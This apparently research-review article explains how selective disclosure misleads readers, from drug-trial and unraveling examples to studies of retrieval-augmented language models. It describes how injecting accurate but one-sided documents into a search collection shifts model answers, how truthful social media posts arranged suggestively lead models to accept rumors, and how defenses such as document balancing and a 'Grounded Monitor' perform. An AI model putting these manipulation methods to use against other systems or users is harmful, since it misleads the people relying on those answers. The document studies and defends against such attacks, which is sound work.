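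A reader who knows the selection rule also can't be led in one direction on average. If the rule is to show three favorable trials whenever possible, the advocate shows three about 81% of the time, and the reader's probability rises to 62%. The other 19% of the time, the advocate has fewer than three to show, and the reader's probability falls below 1% on average. Weighted by how often they occur, these outcomes average to the original 50%. A naive reader's probability rises after one, two or three favorable trials and never falls.

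The reader's probability should also depend on whether the advocate has finished. Suppose the advocate reveals the favorable trials one at a time until none are left. The probability should be 51% after the first trial, 54% after the second, and 62% after the third, since more may be coming. If the advocate then stops, it should fall to 3%. Yudkowsky describes this pattern in a comment on the essay, where confidence rises while the arguer keeps talking and drops sharply at the word "Therefore".

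An opposing advocate can help, but may not if each side can show only part of the evidence. If one side shows every success and the other every failure, the reader sees the whole record. If each side can show only three of the ten trials, and both do, the reader learns only that there were between three and seven successes. A working drug and a useless one are equally likely to produce a result in that range, so the probability that the drug works stays at 50%.

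A reader who doesn't know the selection rule can still assign a probability to each possible rule. If the reader thinks the advocate is equally likely to have picked trials at random or to have deliberately picked three favorable ones, averaging the two rows of the table gives the probability of seeing this display as 0.671 if the drug works and 0.322 if it doesn't. The reader should then put the probability that the drug works at 68%. This is closer to the 62% for deliberate picking than to the 93% for random picking because seeing three favorable trials raises the probability of deliberate picking from 50% to 81%.

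Selection can also occur without an advocate. After Karl Broman tweeted that the first 11 socks from his laundry were all different, Rasmus Bååth used the tweet to estimate how many socks Broman had. *Broman's Socks and the Nature of Scientific Reporting* (2014) points out that the estimate did not account for publication bias in the tweet, which Broman would not have posted unless he had found the socks remarkable.

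A reader who has the complete record needs no such correction. Senn (2008) discusses Dawid's 1994 point that a Bayesian who has already taken all the data into account reaches the same conclusion whether someone chose the question in advance or after looking at the results. The reader needs to correct for selection only when it also determines what they see.

### The unraveling argument

The calculations so far took the selection rule as given, but a sender chooses a rule with the reader's response in mind. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, this makes withholding information pointless. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and the label may be vague but not false.

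A seller with a full box of 100 apples will label it, because buyers will pay more if they know it is full. Buyers can then infer that an unlabeled box holds at most 99. A seller with 99 apples now has a reason to label the box too, so an unlabeled box can hold at most 98, and so on down to zero. The same reasoning applies to vague labels. "At least six apples" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". This chain of reasoning is called *unraveling*.

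Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data but may not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is to assume that anything missing is as unfavorable as it could be, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Applied to the drug, this policy counts every missing trial as a failure. An advocate who has six favorable trials and shows three leaves the reader at 3%, while showing all six would bring the reader to 84%. The advocate therefore shows all the favorable trials, and the reader can work out the rest of the record from what is missing. A one-sided presentation misleads nobody under these conditions, which are strict:

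- *No false statements.* The sender cannot lie, or the reader can catch any lie. Grossman's example is a diamond that the buyer can return if it weighs less than stated.
- *No costs.* Stating and checking a fact are free.
- *Known information.* The reader knows that the sender has the facts, and how many there are.
- *A steady motive.* The sender gains from every improvement in the reader's opinion, however small, and the reader knows this.
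- *A skeptical reader.* The reader draws the worst conclusion from silence. Grossman stresses that this takes only reasoning about the seller's incentives, not experience with the seller.

### Where unraveling stops

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the reader knows how much evidence exists. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer cannot verify it for others to explore. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) describes an early model of that case by Dye (1985), in which a sender has either one piece of evidence or none. Senders with unfavorable evidence stay silent, and the reader cannot distinguish them from senders who have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive.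 The seller announces a good result and stays silent about a bad one, but buyers cannot treat silence as proof of low quality because the test may have been inconclusive.

Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers hedge funds, which trade with their own money for a while before they accept outside investors. Investors don't know when this period began, so a manager can cut off a bad start and show only the more recent returns. Investors always have some doubt, because however long the record they see, a longer one might exist.

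In the drug example, uncertainty about the number of trials helps advocates who hide failures and hurts those who have none to hide. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that researchers ran three trials or ten, and knows that the advocate shows every favorable one. Three favorable trials then support a probability of 55%. If the reader knew the total, that probability would be 93% for three trials and 3% for ten. Gao finds the same pattern in a model of large datasets. Senders with little data or a good product disclose everything and still face suspicion, while senders with a lot of data can benefit from omitting the bad results.

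An advocate can sometimes even benefit from hiding favorable results. Suppose an advocate has four successes in ten trials. Showing all four reveals that there were ten trials, so the reader concludes that six failed, which supports only 16%. If the advocate shows only three, they could pass for a complete record of three trials. Gao calls this an imitation strategy. For a reader who expects it, three favorable trials support less than the 55% above. In Gao's model, the advocate returns to full disclosure as the reader's uncertainty about the amount of data vanishes.

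Disclosure costs also stop the chain. Suppose that each number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that buyers pay $1 per expected apple, and that a certified label costs $10. If sellers with 19 or fewer apples stay silent, an unlabeled box holds 9.5 apples on average and sells for $9.50. A seller with 20 apples would earn $10 after paying for the label, so she discloses, but a seller with 19 would earn only $9, so she stays silent. An unlabeled box therefore holds fewer apples than average but is usually not empty, and a buyer would be wrong to assume that it is.

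The reader's limited attention has a similar effect. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, and showed that the salesman may then present the most favorable ones. If the buyer can take in only three trials, this is the same selection rule that supported 62%. The buyer can't treat the missing trials as failures, because the salesman had no room to show them.

Unraveling is also incomplete if only some readers are skeptical. Suppose labels are free again, but half of all buyers assume an unlabeled box is average and pay $50 for it. The other half work out which sellers stay silent. If sellers meet buyers at random, sellers with 33 or fewer apples do best to leave their boxes unlabeled. Skeptical buyers pay $16.50 for an unlabeled box, which is the true average, and naive buyers overpay by $33.50 on average. A skeptical reader therefore has to judge how skeptical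 the sender expects readers to be. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists naive receivers among the known obstacles to unraveling, along with disclosure costs and uncertainty about whether the sender has evidence.

The sender may also have no motive to disclose everything. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes a bundle. The buyer takes it when expected quality is at least 0.75. If the seller announces only that quality is above 0.5, expected quality is 0.75 and the buyer takes the bundle. Sellers with the best products have no reason to say more, because they can't sell more than the bundle, and their silence lets sellers with quality between 0.5 and 0.75 sell it too. Ali and colleagues study cases where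 full disclosure gains the sender nothing, such as a shopper who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she would pay and is then charged that amount.

Selective disclosure does not always hurt the receiver. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and campaigns that choose what to reveal based on what they have learned about each person's preferences, and finds that both the sender and the receiver can benefit.

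### Three kinds of false conclusion

Suppose the drug does not work, but a reader who has seen three favorable trials is confident that it does. What went wrong depends on the rule used to select the trials and on what the reader knew about that rule.

The evidence may have warranted the false belief. If the advocate chose the trials at random, a useless drug still produces three favorable results 2.7% of the time, and a reader who becomes 93% confident that it works has reasoned correctly but been unlucky. The same is true of a reader who had good reason to think the trials were a random sample, even if someone had secretly hand-picked them. Better reasoning would not have prevented the mistake, though more evidence might have.

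The false belief may instead come from *naive updating*. In this case, the reader knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the advocate picked favorable trials on purpose, but still became 93% confident that the drug works when the evidence supported 62%. The error matters because an advocate who picks trials on purpose can present results this favorable for 62% of useless drugs, compared with 2.7% if the trials are picked at random. Naive updating is still an error when the drug happens to work, so a correct conclusion does not show that the reader allowed for selection.

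The remaining possibility is *an inference that no selection rule would justify*. A sender who already knew the truth could use any set of facts as a private code for it, so we assume that the sender chooses which trials to show by looking only at the results. The reader's probability must then be some average of the probabilities that the possible complete records would support. Three favorable trials are consistent with anything from three successes in ten, which supports 3.3%, to ten in ten, which supports 99.98%. A reader who ends up at 1% or 99.99% is mistaken under every such rule. A reader who becomes more confident on learning the color of the pills is also mistaken, if the color is unrelated to whether the drug works and to the sender's reasons for mentioning it.

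An observer can't identify naive updating without knowing what the reader had reason to believe about the selection, because 93% is the right answer for someone who reasonably assumed a random draw. A probability of 99.99%, however, is wrong whatever the reader assumed about the selection.

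## True documents from one side of a question

When a model answers from retrieved documents, a program called a retriever applies the selection rule. It typically converts the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, which are similar for texts about similar things. It then ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the question's and gives the model the top few, often five.

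This ranking measures relevance and does not account for balance. Passages for and against school uniforms are both relevant, so differences in wording decide which ones reach the top five. Some retrievers also penalize passages that resemble ones already chosen. This removes near-duplicates, but all five passages can still favor uniforms, each for a different reason.

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested retrievers on about 3,200 contested questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. The best retriever's top five passages covered every listed viewpoint on only about 40% of the questions. The missing viewpoints were usually available, since the combined top 100 results of several retrievers searching a large snapshot of the web covered every viewpoint on 89% of the questions. When the top five left out a side, it was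 usually the opposing one. Searching with a statement that took a side also returned more passages supporting that side. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) reports that retrievers similarly favored supporting documents even when the questions were neutral and the collection was balanced between the two sides.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search tools and found that their research modes gave one-sided answers to most debate questions (54.7% for GPT-5 and 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot). The audit tested whole products, so its figures do not separate the retriever's contribution from the model's.

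### How far one-sided documents move answers

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone adds accurate but one-sided documents to the collection a model searches. They used 210 contested questions on 42 topics, including over-the-counter birth control and electronic voting machines. The collection already held arguments from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. For each topic, the researchers added two to seven documents written by a language model, all taking the same side.

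Two human checkers examined 252 of the 588 added documents (43%) and, after settling their disagreements, confirmed that all 252 were accurate and one-sided. A document counted as accurate if the source passages supplied with it supported every checkable claim it made, even if the sources themselves were wrong.

A separate model, GPT-5 mini, labeled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The *stance score* is the average of these labels over all the questions, leaving out refusals. A score of +0.37 could mean, for example, that 50% of the answers were supporting, 37% neutral and 13% opposing. Before the researchers added anything, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.04. As they added more documents, its score moved further in the documents' direction:

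| Average share of added documents among a topic's ProCon documents | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Added documents made up more of what the model read than these shares indicate. When the share was 18.9%, the five documents the model received included an average of 1.7 added ones (35%) in the supporting case and 1.4 (28%) in the opposing case.

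Yang and colleagues also tested four models from other developers at the 18.9% share. With supporting documents added, their scores ranged from +0.318 for Gemma 4 31B to +0.495 for Llama 4 Maverick, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 in between. With opposing documents added, Gemma scored only −0.095, while the other three scored between −0.314 and −0.424.

In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) found the same pattern using 452 contested questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. They added one, five or ten one-sided passages per question and tested Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1. To measure stance, they represented passages with differing opinions on a question as lists of numbers, found the direction in which these lists varied most, and measured each text's position along it. On 350 passages, this measure closely matched GPT-5.2's ratings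 on a seven-point scale (a rank correlation of 0.91). All three models' answers shifted toward the added passages by similar amounts, even though the prompt told the models to think critically about what they read. More passages produced larger shifts.

The evidence that these passages were true is weaker. An automated fact-checker could judge only about 30% of their sentences. It rated 73% to 79% of those as supported and the rest as refuted. In the collection's ordinary passages, it rated only 63% of the judged sentences as supported, which suggests that many of the refutations were the checker's mistakes.

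Language models wrote the added text in both studies. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) instead used human-written arguments from ProCon, placed directly in the context without a retriever. Models answered neutral questions on 107 issues by picking one of two positions. The context held no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers for each side. Five models answered on every issue, and four more answered on the ten issues that divided the first five most.

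When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether historic statues should come down. It favored removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, every time it saw only arguments against the law, but only 6.7% of the time when one of the arguments was favorable.

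Many answers were harder to move. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it saw any arguments. For each of the five models tested on the full set, there were some issues where one-sided arguments did not shift its position. The arguments occasionally backfired. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became 12.2 percentage points more favorable to banning TikTok after reading only arguments against a ban.

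### Biased searches with steady verdicts

A biased search had much less effect in HerO, a fact-checking system. HerO has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then searches for real documents that resemble it. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it, or presented both sides. They left the rest of the system unchanged and ran it on 500 real-world claims with known verdicts from the AVeriTeC dataset.

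The searches changed, and only 42% to 56% of the documents retrieved by either of two versions were retrieved by both. But the verdicts hardly changed. Supportive articles raised the share of claims rated "supported" by 4 percentage points and lowered the share rated "refuted" by the same amount. The other two versions changed no share by more than 0.8 points.

The most likely explanation is that the searches found different documents without changing which side those documents favored. Bakke and Heggelund biased the search text but did not measure the stance of the documents it found. In an example they trace in full, about a politician's alleged link to health care fraud, any two versions shared at least two of their top three documents. The model also refused to write at least one of the supportive articles for 94 of the 500 claims, which weakened the supportive version.

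The small changes in the totals may also hide larger changes in individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the fraud example, the original system and its three variants reached three different verdicts from largely the same evidence.

The type of question probably matters as well, because contested questions have plenty of accurate documents on both sides, while a search for evidence supporting a plainly false claim may find little that is accurate. Consistent with this, Wu and Saxena saw smaller shifts on two other datasets with narrower questions, and they expect one-sided material to be hard to produce on topics with a strong factual consensus.

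A model's prior knowledge could also keep a verdict from changing, but it explains little of this result. When Bakke and Heggelund had Llama judge the claims without any documents, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of the 500, compared with 12 for the original system. The two sets of verdicts agreed on only 31.2% of claims, so the documents must have decided many of them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), fact-checking models that were not given the relevant evidence still reached a definite verdict on 21 to 43 of 300 claims. Between 63% and 81% of those verdicts matched the reference, which suggests that models do fall back on what they know, but only for a minority of claims.

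On contested questions, models change their first answer much more often when none of the documents they are given support it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models web documents on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions. The full, mixed set of documents changed 10% to 22% of the answers the models had given without documents, while documents that all opposed the first answer changed 63% to 68%. A biased search that still returns some documents from both sides should therefore change relatively few answers.

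Naphade also found that the probability of "yes" changed less in larger models. In a trend fitted to ten models, the average change fell from about 18 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to about 12 at 70 billion. Llama 3.1 8B is near the small end of that range, so its size does not explain its steady verdicts.

The task format may also hide shifts. HerO chooses among four verdicts, so evidence that would change the tone of a written answer can leave the verdict unchanged. One of the four verdicts is for conflicting evidence, but models use it too rarely. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested models on 150 AVeriTeC claims for which "conflicting" was the right label, and they answered "supported" or "refuted" on 18.7% to 48.0% of them. When asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models answered yes in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a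 side.

The format of a question can matter even when the arguments stay the same. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, wrote one-sided arguments on 30 contested questions, checked them for false information, and showed them to five models. When the questions were direct, the arguments raised gpt-oss-120b's share of "yes" answers from 13% to 60%. When asked instead to confirm a statement with "yes" or "no", it stayed neutral on all 30, with or without the arguments. Arguments written for other questions had less effect, so the models were responding at least partly to the content.

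None of these studies changed the type of question while keeping the documents, the model and the answer format the same, so it is unknown how much each explanation contributes.

### Is a changed stance a false belief?

Whether statues should come down depends on values as well as facts. If a model comes to favor removal after reading arguments for it, no fact makes its new stance false. Triedman and Shmatikov therefore take no position on whether models should be easier or harder to persuade. Some change in stance is also reasonable, because even hand-picked evidence can carry some weight, as in the drug example.

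The results of *Factual Yet One-Sided* are even harder to interpret as false beliefs because Yang and colleagues told the models to answer only from the documents, and not to refuse or call the documents insufficient. An answer that favored the same side as the documents may have been just a good summary of them.

A model's answer reflects a false belief only if it states or implies something false about the world. Many contested questions involve matters of fact. One of Wu and Saxena's examples asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, and the skewed answer emphasizes reports of lasting fatigue. A one-sided answer can also imply that most of the evidence points one way, which is a factual claim even when the question is about values. A stance score does not distinguish these factual errors from a change in how the model weighs competing values, but researchers could test for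 false beliefs directly, for example by asking the model what share of studies found harm.

Even a false belief would not prove that the models updated naively, because they usually had no information about how the documents were chosen. In one version of their experiment, Yang and colleagues warned the model that the documents might be unbalanced and told it to weigh both sides evenly. The warning alone reduced the stance score by about a third when supporting documents were added and by about a tenth when opposing ones were. But a model allowed to use only the documents cannot supply the arguments they leave out.

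### Balancing the documents

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose changes the documents themselves. A small classifier labels the retriever's top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then gives the model the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If it is short of any type, it searches down to rank 50. Finally, it adds the warning about unbalanced documents. At the 18.9% share, Claude Opus 4.8 scored as follows:

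| What the model received | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five and the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced five | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced five and the warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The full remedy moved the score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350 across all four shares and both directions, although chance could explain the improvement at the lowest share. The four models from other developers ended with scores between −0.034 and +0.063.

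The remedy adds little computing time and requires no extra calls to the language model. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to generate an answer, and about 950 milliseconds (16%) on an ordinary processor. In a collection with no added documents, GPT-5.4 rated answers produced with the remedy 4.5 out of 5 for covering the relevant arguments, compared with 4.0 without it, and accuracy barely changed.

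The balance depends on the classifier, which labeled about 90% of the added documents correctly. In one case, it labeled two documents as opposing electronic voting machines, although they supported the machines by attacking online voting. The "balanced" set of five therefore contained four supporting documents and no opposing ones.

Wu and Saxena propose a filter that uses a relevance cutoff instead of quotas. It sets the cutoff where the stances of the passages above it differ most from those below, and discards every passage above it. This made the shift in answers 2.5 to 8.6 times smaller and took about 465 milliseconds. Because the filter discards the passages closest to the question, it also loses useful ones. With no one-sided passages added, the retrieval score for relevant passages fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

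### When equal numbers mislead

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes *false balance* as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or expert consensus clearly favors one of them. A quota of two documents for each side can make the views seem equally credible even when every document is accurate.

Each trial of the earlier drug has a 0.7 chance of a favorable result if the drug works and a 0.3 chance if it does not. Suppose the probability that it works again starts at 50%, and researchers have run 20 independent trials, with 4 favorable and 16 unfavorable results. Each favorable result cancels an unfavorable one, which leaves 12 unfavorable results. The odds that the drug works are therefore (3/7)¹², or about 1 to 26,000.

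| What the reader sees | Favorable trials | Unfavorable trials | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 trials | 4 | 16 | 0.004% |
| Five trials in the same proportion | 1 | 4 | 7% |
| Two of each, plus a neutral description | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The middle row assumes that the reader treats the five trials as a fair sample. The balanced set leaves the reader at 50%, the same as seeing no trials. Knowing about the quota does not change this, for the same reason that the reader was left at 50% after hearing two opposing advocates, each limited to three trials.

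Models don't necessarily create false balance by themselves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models on settled science with users who expressed skepticism. None became more skeptical in response, and one, a Llama model, asserted the consensus more strongly. When a quota determines the documents, however, the false balance is already in them, and a model told to use only those documents has little to correct it with. The Affordable Care Act example shows that one dissenting argument can outweigh several on the other side.

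When documents are shown in proportion, anyone can change the proportion by adding more documents. The proportion is also a poor guide when many of the documents repeat one source. A quota limits the influence of added documents, but it also discards any information in the true proportion. The loss is small for the questions in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, which have no widely accepted answer. But for a question about vaccine safety, the same rule would reserve two of the five places for documents against the vaccine, however weak their evidence.

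A system could keep the balanced set and also tell the model how many documents it found on each side. In the drug example, the counts of 4 and 16 would be enough for the model to reach the right answer, provided the trials were independent and nobody had padded the collection.

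## Separate facts joined into a false story

A model can reach a false conclusion that no statement in its context argues for, because it adds a connection between the statements. *Gap-filling* is supplying an unstated link between true facts. The model may infer that one event came before another, that one caused another, that two descriptions refer to the same thing, or that someone meant something to happen.

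Ahmed Merabet was a police officer who died in the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015. Suppose a model reads that he was at the scene when the attack began, and reads later that he had died. It concludes that he was the first victim. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Merabet was at the scene when the attack began.
2. He died in the attack.
3. Nobody else died before him.

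The context contains only the first two. The third, the missing premise, is false because the gunmen killed journalists inside the building first.

The two stated facts are still some evidence that Merabet died first. Twelve people died, so a reader who knew nothing about the order of deaths would give him a 1 in 12 chance (8%) of dying first. If being there at the start made him three times as likely to die first as each of the other eleven, the chance would be 3/14, or 21%. A reader who is nearly certain has treated the missing premise as if it were stated in the context.

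Most gap-filling is harmless, and nobody could follow a story without it. If John and Marilyn fight and then break up in a story, readers who assume the fight led to the breakup are usually right. Film editors rely on a similar habit, the Kuleshov effect, in which viewers see different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the images around it.

### Rumors suggested by accurate posts

Hu, Huang and colleagues tested whether accurate social media posts could lead language models to accept rumors that the posts did not establish (*Lying with Truths*, January 2026). Hu, He and colleagues added experiments on why this happens and how to prevent it (*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, November 2026). They call the failure *narrative overfitting*, meaning that a model confidently accepts an unsupported link because the link makes true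 fragments fit together as a story.

The researchers took their material from PHEME, a collection of tweets about breaking news in which journalists had labeled the rumors as true, false or unverified. They used 1,090 rumors as targets, drawn from six events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, a siege in a Sydney café, the protests in Ferguson, a shooting in Ottawa, the crash of a Germanwings plane, and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view in 2015. For each target, GPT-4.1-mini selected accurate material about the same event and arranged it into a short feed of posts that suggested the rumor without presenting it as fact. The same model checked the posts against the source tweets.

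Fourteen models then read the feeds. Before seeing the target, each model reported its interpretation of the posts and its confidence in it. It then saw the target and judged whether the feed supported it, answering "true" or "false." The researchers ran this five times per target.

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumors. Acceptance ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models were often confident as well. For 56 of the 84 model-event pairs, in at least half of the runs the model had a confidence of 0.8 or more in the first report and then accepted the rumor.

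Models linked the facts in several ways. In the Sydney feed, a count of 13 people appeared near reports about hostages, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. In the Ferguson feed, police released video footage and news coverage turned to the character of Michael Brown, whom an officer had shot. The model inferred that the police were leading a smear campaign. The feeds did not always work, and only two of five runs accepted a rumor that journalists had been told to stay in Moscow for a major Kremlin announcement.

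In a later control, three smaller models judged 158 of the rumors both with a feed and from general knowledge alone, to measure how much of this acceptance came from the feeds. Qwen2.5-7B called 5.8% of the rumors true without a feed and 57.2% with the original feeds. The rate rose from 6.3% to 60.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.8% to 89.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Acceptance also depended on how the facts were put together. For the Charlie Hebdo rumors, it was 26.8% with feeds written by a single prompt and 77.0% with the full method.

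Having a group of models check the rumors removed few of the errors. When a rumor counted as accepted only if at least three of five runs endorsed it, the groups accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumors. A judge model that read the feed and all five first reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. All five reports came from the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence. The judge was also a weak choice, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had accepted 76.8% of the rumors as an ordinary reader of the feeds.

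### What "rumor" means in the dataset

The dataset's "rumors" include claims that nobody had shown to be false, so a 70% acceptance rate is not a 70% rate of false belief. The January paper calls the targets fabricated, but both papers state that the targets include tweets labeled unverified as well as tweets labeled false.

*All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) gives the counts for each event in the original data. For all six events, the false and unverified tweets add up to exactly the number of targets that Hu and colleagues list. *ISBC* (2026), which uses the same archive, reports matching totals for five of the events. The table shows these counts beside the average acceptance rates.

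| Event | Labeled false | Labeled unverified | Acceptance, proprietary models | Acceptance, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 116 | 149 | 78.0% | 69.3% |
| Sydney siege | 86 | 54 | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Ferguson | 8 | 266 | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| Ottawa shooting | 72 | 69 | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Germanwings crash | 111 | 33 | 64.7% | 61.4% |
| Putin missing | 9 | 117 | 51.8% | 54.5% |
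| Total | 402 | 688 | | |

About 63% of the targets were therefore unverified, and some of those may be true. One of the example rumors, that the Ottawa gunman was a Canadian convert to Islam, is true. A model that accepted it may have concluded more than its feed supported, but did not form a false belief.

The labels are also uncertain. Professional journalists assigned them, and when a member of Kochkina's team independently labeled the rumors from the five largest events, the two sets of labels agreed only 60% to 65% of the time.

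The headline figure is best read as the rate at which models accepted claims that their feeds were not supposed to establish. Accepting such a claim is a failure of reasoning even if the claim is true. Neither paper separates its acceptance rates by label, so we don't know how many of the accepted claims were false. The Germanwings row gives some indication, because models accepted more than 60% of its targets and most of those targets were labeled false. The rate was similar for Ferguson, where nearly all the targets were unverified.

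The figure of 1,090 also overstates the variety of the test, because it counts tweets, many of which repeat the same rumor. Elsewhere in the November paper, the researchers remove duplicates and are left with 158 distinct claims. The published percentages seem to come from this smaller set. For example, most of the Putin figures are multiples of one-thirtieth, which is what six claims with five runs each would produce. If so, the Germanwings row is based on about eleven claims.

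### Influence is not support

To find out which posts were doing the work, Hu and colleagues measured the *pull* of each post:

pull = log-odds of the rumor after reading that post alone − log-odds of the rumor with no posts

The researchers tested six small open-weight models on 223 feeds covering 37 rumors, all of which the source record refutes. The feeds had all misled another model already, so the sample includes only successful ones. For each feed, the researchers deleted the post with the strongest pull toward the false belief, and separately deleted one of the other posts at random.

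Averaged over the six models, deleting the strongest post lowered the log-odds of the rumor by 2.73 more than deleting a random one, which is equivalent to dividing the odds by about 15. This difference ranged from 0.08 for the smallest DeepSeek model to 7.71 for Qwen2.5-14B. Deleting the strongest post changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of feeds, against 4.8% for a random post. Before any deletion, the models accepted the rumor in about 60% of feeds on average, so they still accepted roughly three-quarters of those rumors without the strongest post.

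The strongest post had little effect outside its story. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary reports about the same event, the log-odds of the rumor rose by 0.08 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its effect apparently depended on the other fragments in the story.

A monitoring system could use such measurements to look for manipulation, for instance by checking whether a few posts pull much harder than the rest. This looked promising on the real tweets, where the *spread* of the pulls (their standard deviation) was larger in a misleading feed than in an ordinary one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

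But ordinary reports differ from misleading feeds in many ways, including that nobody wrote them to make a point. To separate these differences, the researchers built synthetic worlds of entities joined by known relations such as "happened before" or "is inside". A claim is true in such a world if a chain of relations establishes it. For example, if a delivery came before a meeting and the meeting came before a fire, then the delivery came before the fire. If a phone call also came before the fire but nothing connects it with the delivery, no selection of facts can establish that the delivery came before the call, although a story can still suggest that it did.

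The researchers had the same language model write three kinds of story from these worlds. Some used facts selected to suggest an unsupported claim, some used relevant facts selected at random and told in favor of an unsupported claim, and some used facts that really did establish their claim. They then compared the spread of the pulls:

| Misleading stories compared with | How often the misleading story had the larger spread |
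|---|---|
| Stories from randomly selected facts (eight models) | 42% to 55% |
| Stories whose facts establish the claim (three models) | 28%, 41% and 51% |

The signal did not distinguish misleading stories from valid ones. For Qwen3-8B it was reversed, with valid stories usually showing a larger spread than misleading ones. A threshold set to leave 90% of plain, short lists of facts unflagged would have flagged 81% to 100% of the valid stories.

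The result makes sense because decisive evidence also strongly influences belief. Removing the key fact from a sound argument should lower belief in its conclusion, just as removing the most suggestive post lowered belief in the rumors. We therefore can't tell from the size of a fact's influence on a model whether that much influence was justified. The experiment tested only one measure of influence, but the same objection applies to any measure based on influence alone.

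### A check for direct support

Hu and colleagues therefore propose checking how each post relates to the claim. Their Grounded Monitor uses GPT-4.1-mini to label each post according to whether it would establish the claim if the post is accurate, makes the claim plausible without establishing it, counts against it, or has no bearing on it. For the claim "the airport has closed", an official closure notice would establish it, while reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers would only make it plausible.

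The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

promotion = (establishing posts + plausible-making posts − opposing posts) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

It limits the result to between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if promotion is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. A feed of seven posts, where five make the claim plausible, one opposes it and one is irrelevant, scores (5 − 1)/4 = 1 and triggers the alarm.

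In the main test, four models judged 158 rumors and 80 true claims. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the feeds for the true claims in the same suggestive style. An answer counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumor. When the alarm was triggered, the model received a warning that no post established the claim and an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the claim was only plausible. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original feeds, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with feeds regenerated around fictional names.

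The highest accuracy with the monitor was 76.8%, which is less impressive considering that a model could score 66% by never accepting a claim. It would be right about all 158 rumors and wrong about all 80 true claims. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the "uncertain" option, because the baseline models had neither.

The larger weakness is that most of the true claims also lacked direct support. The monitor found an establishing post in 38.8% of the feeds for true claims and only 6.3% of the feeds for rumors, but this still leaves 49 of the 80 true claims without one. Their feeds promoted them almost as strongly as the other feeds promoted rumors (average scores of 0.889 and 0.900), so the monitor would wrongly flag many of them. The reported false-alarm rate of 4.4% comes from a much easier comparison with ordinary tweets, most of which were unrelated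 to the rumor.

The monitor also misses support that comes from combining posts. Two altitude readings a minute apart can together establish that a plane descended rapidly. Because neither is enough alone, the monitor would label both as only making the claim plausible. In the synthetic worlds, valid arguments of this kind were among those that models accepted most reliably. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to list every premise a conclusion needs and link each one to its source. In the Merabet example, the list would include "nobody else died before him" and show no source for it.

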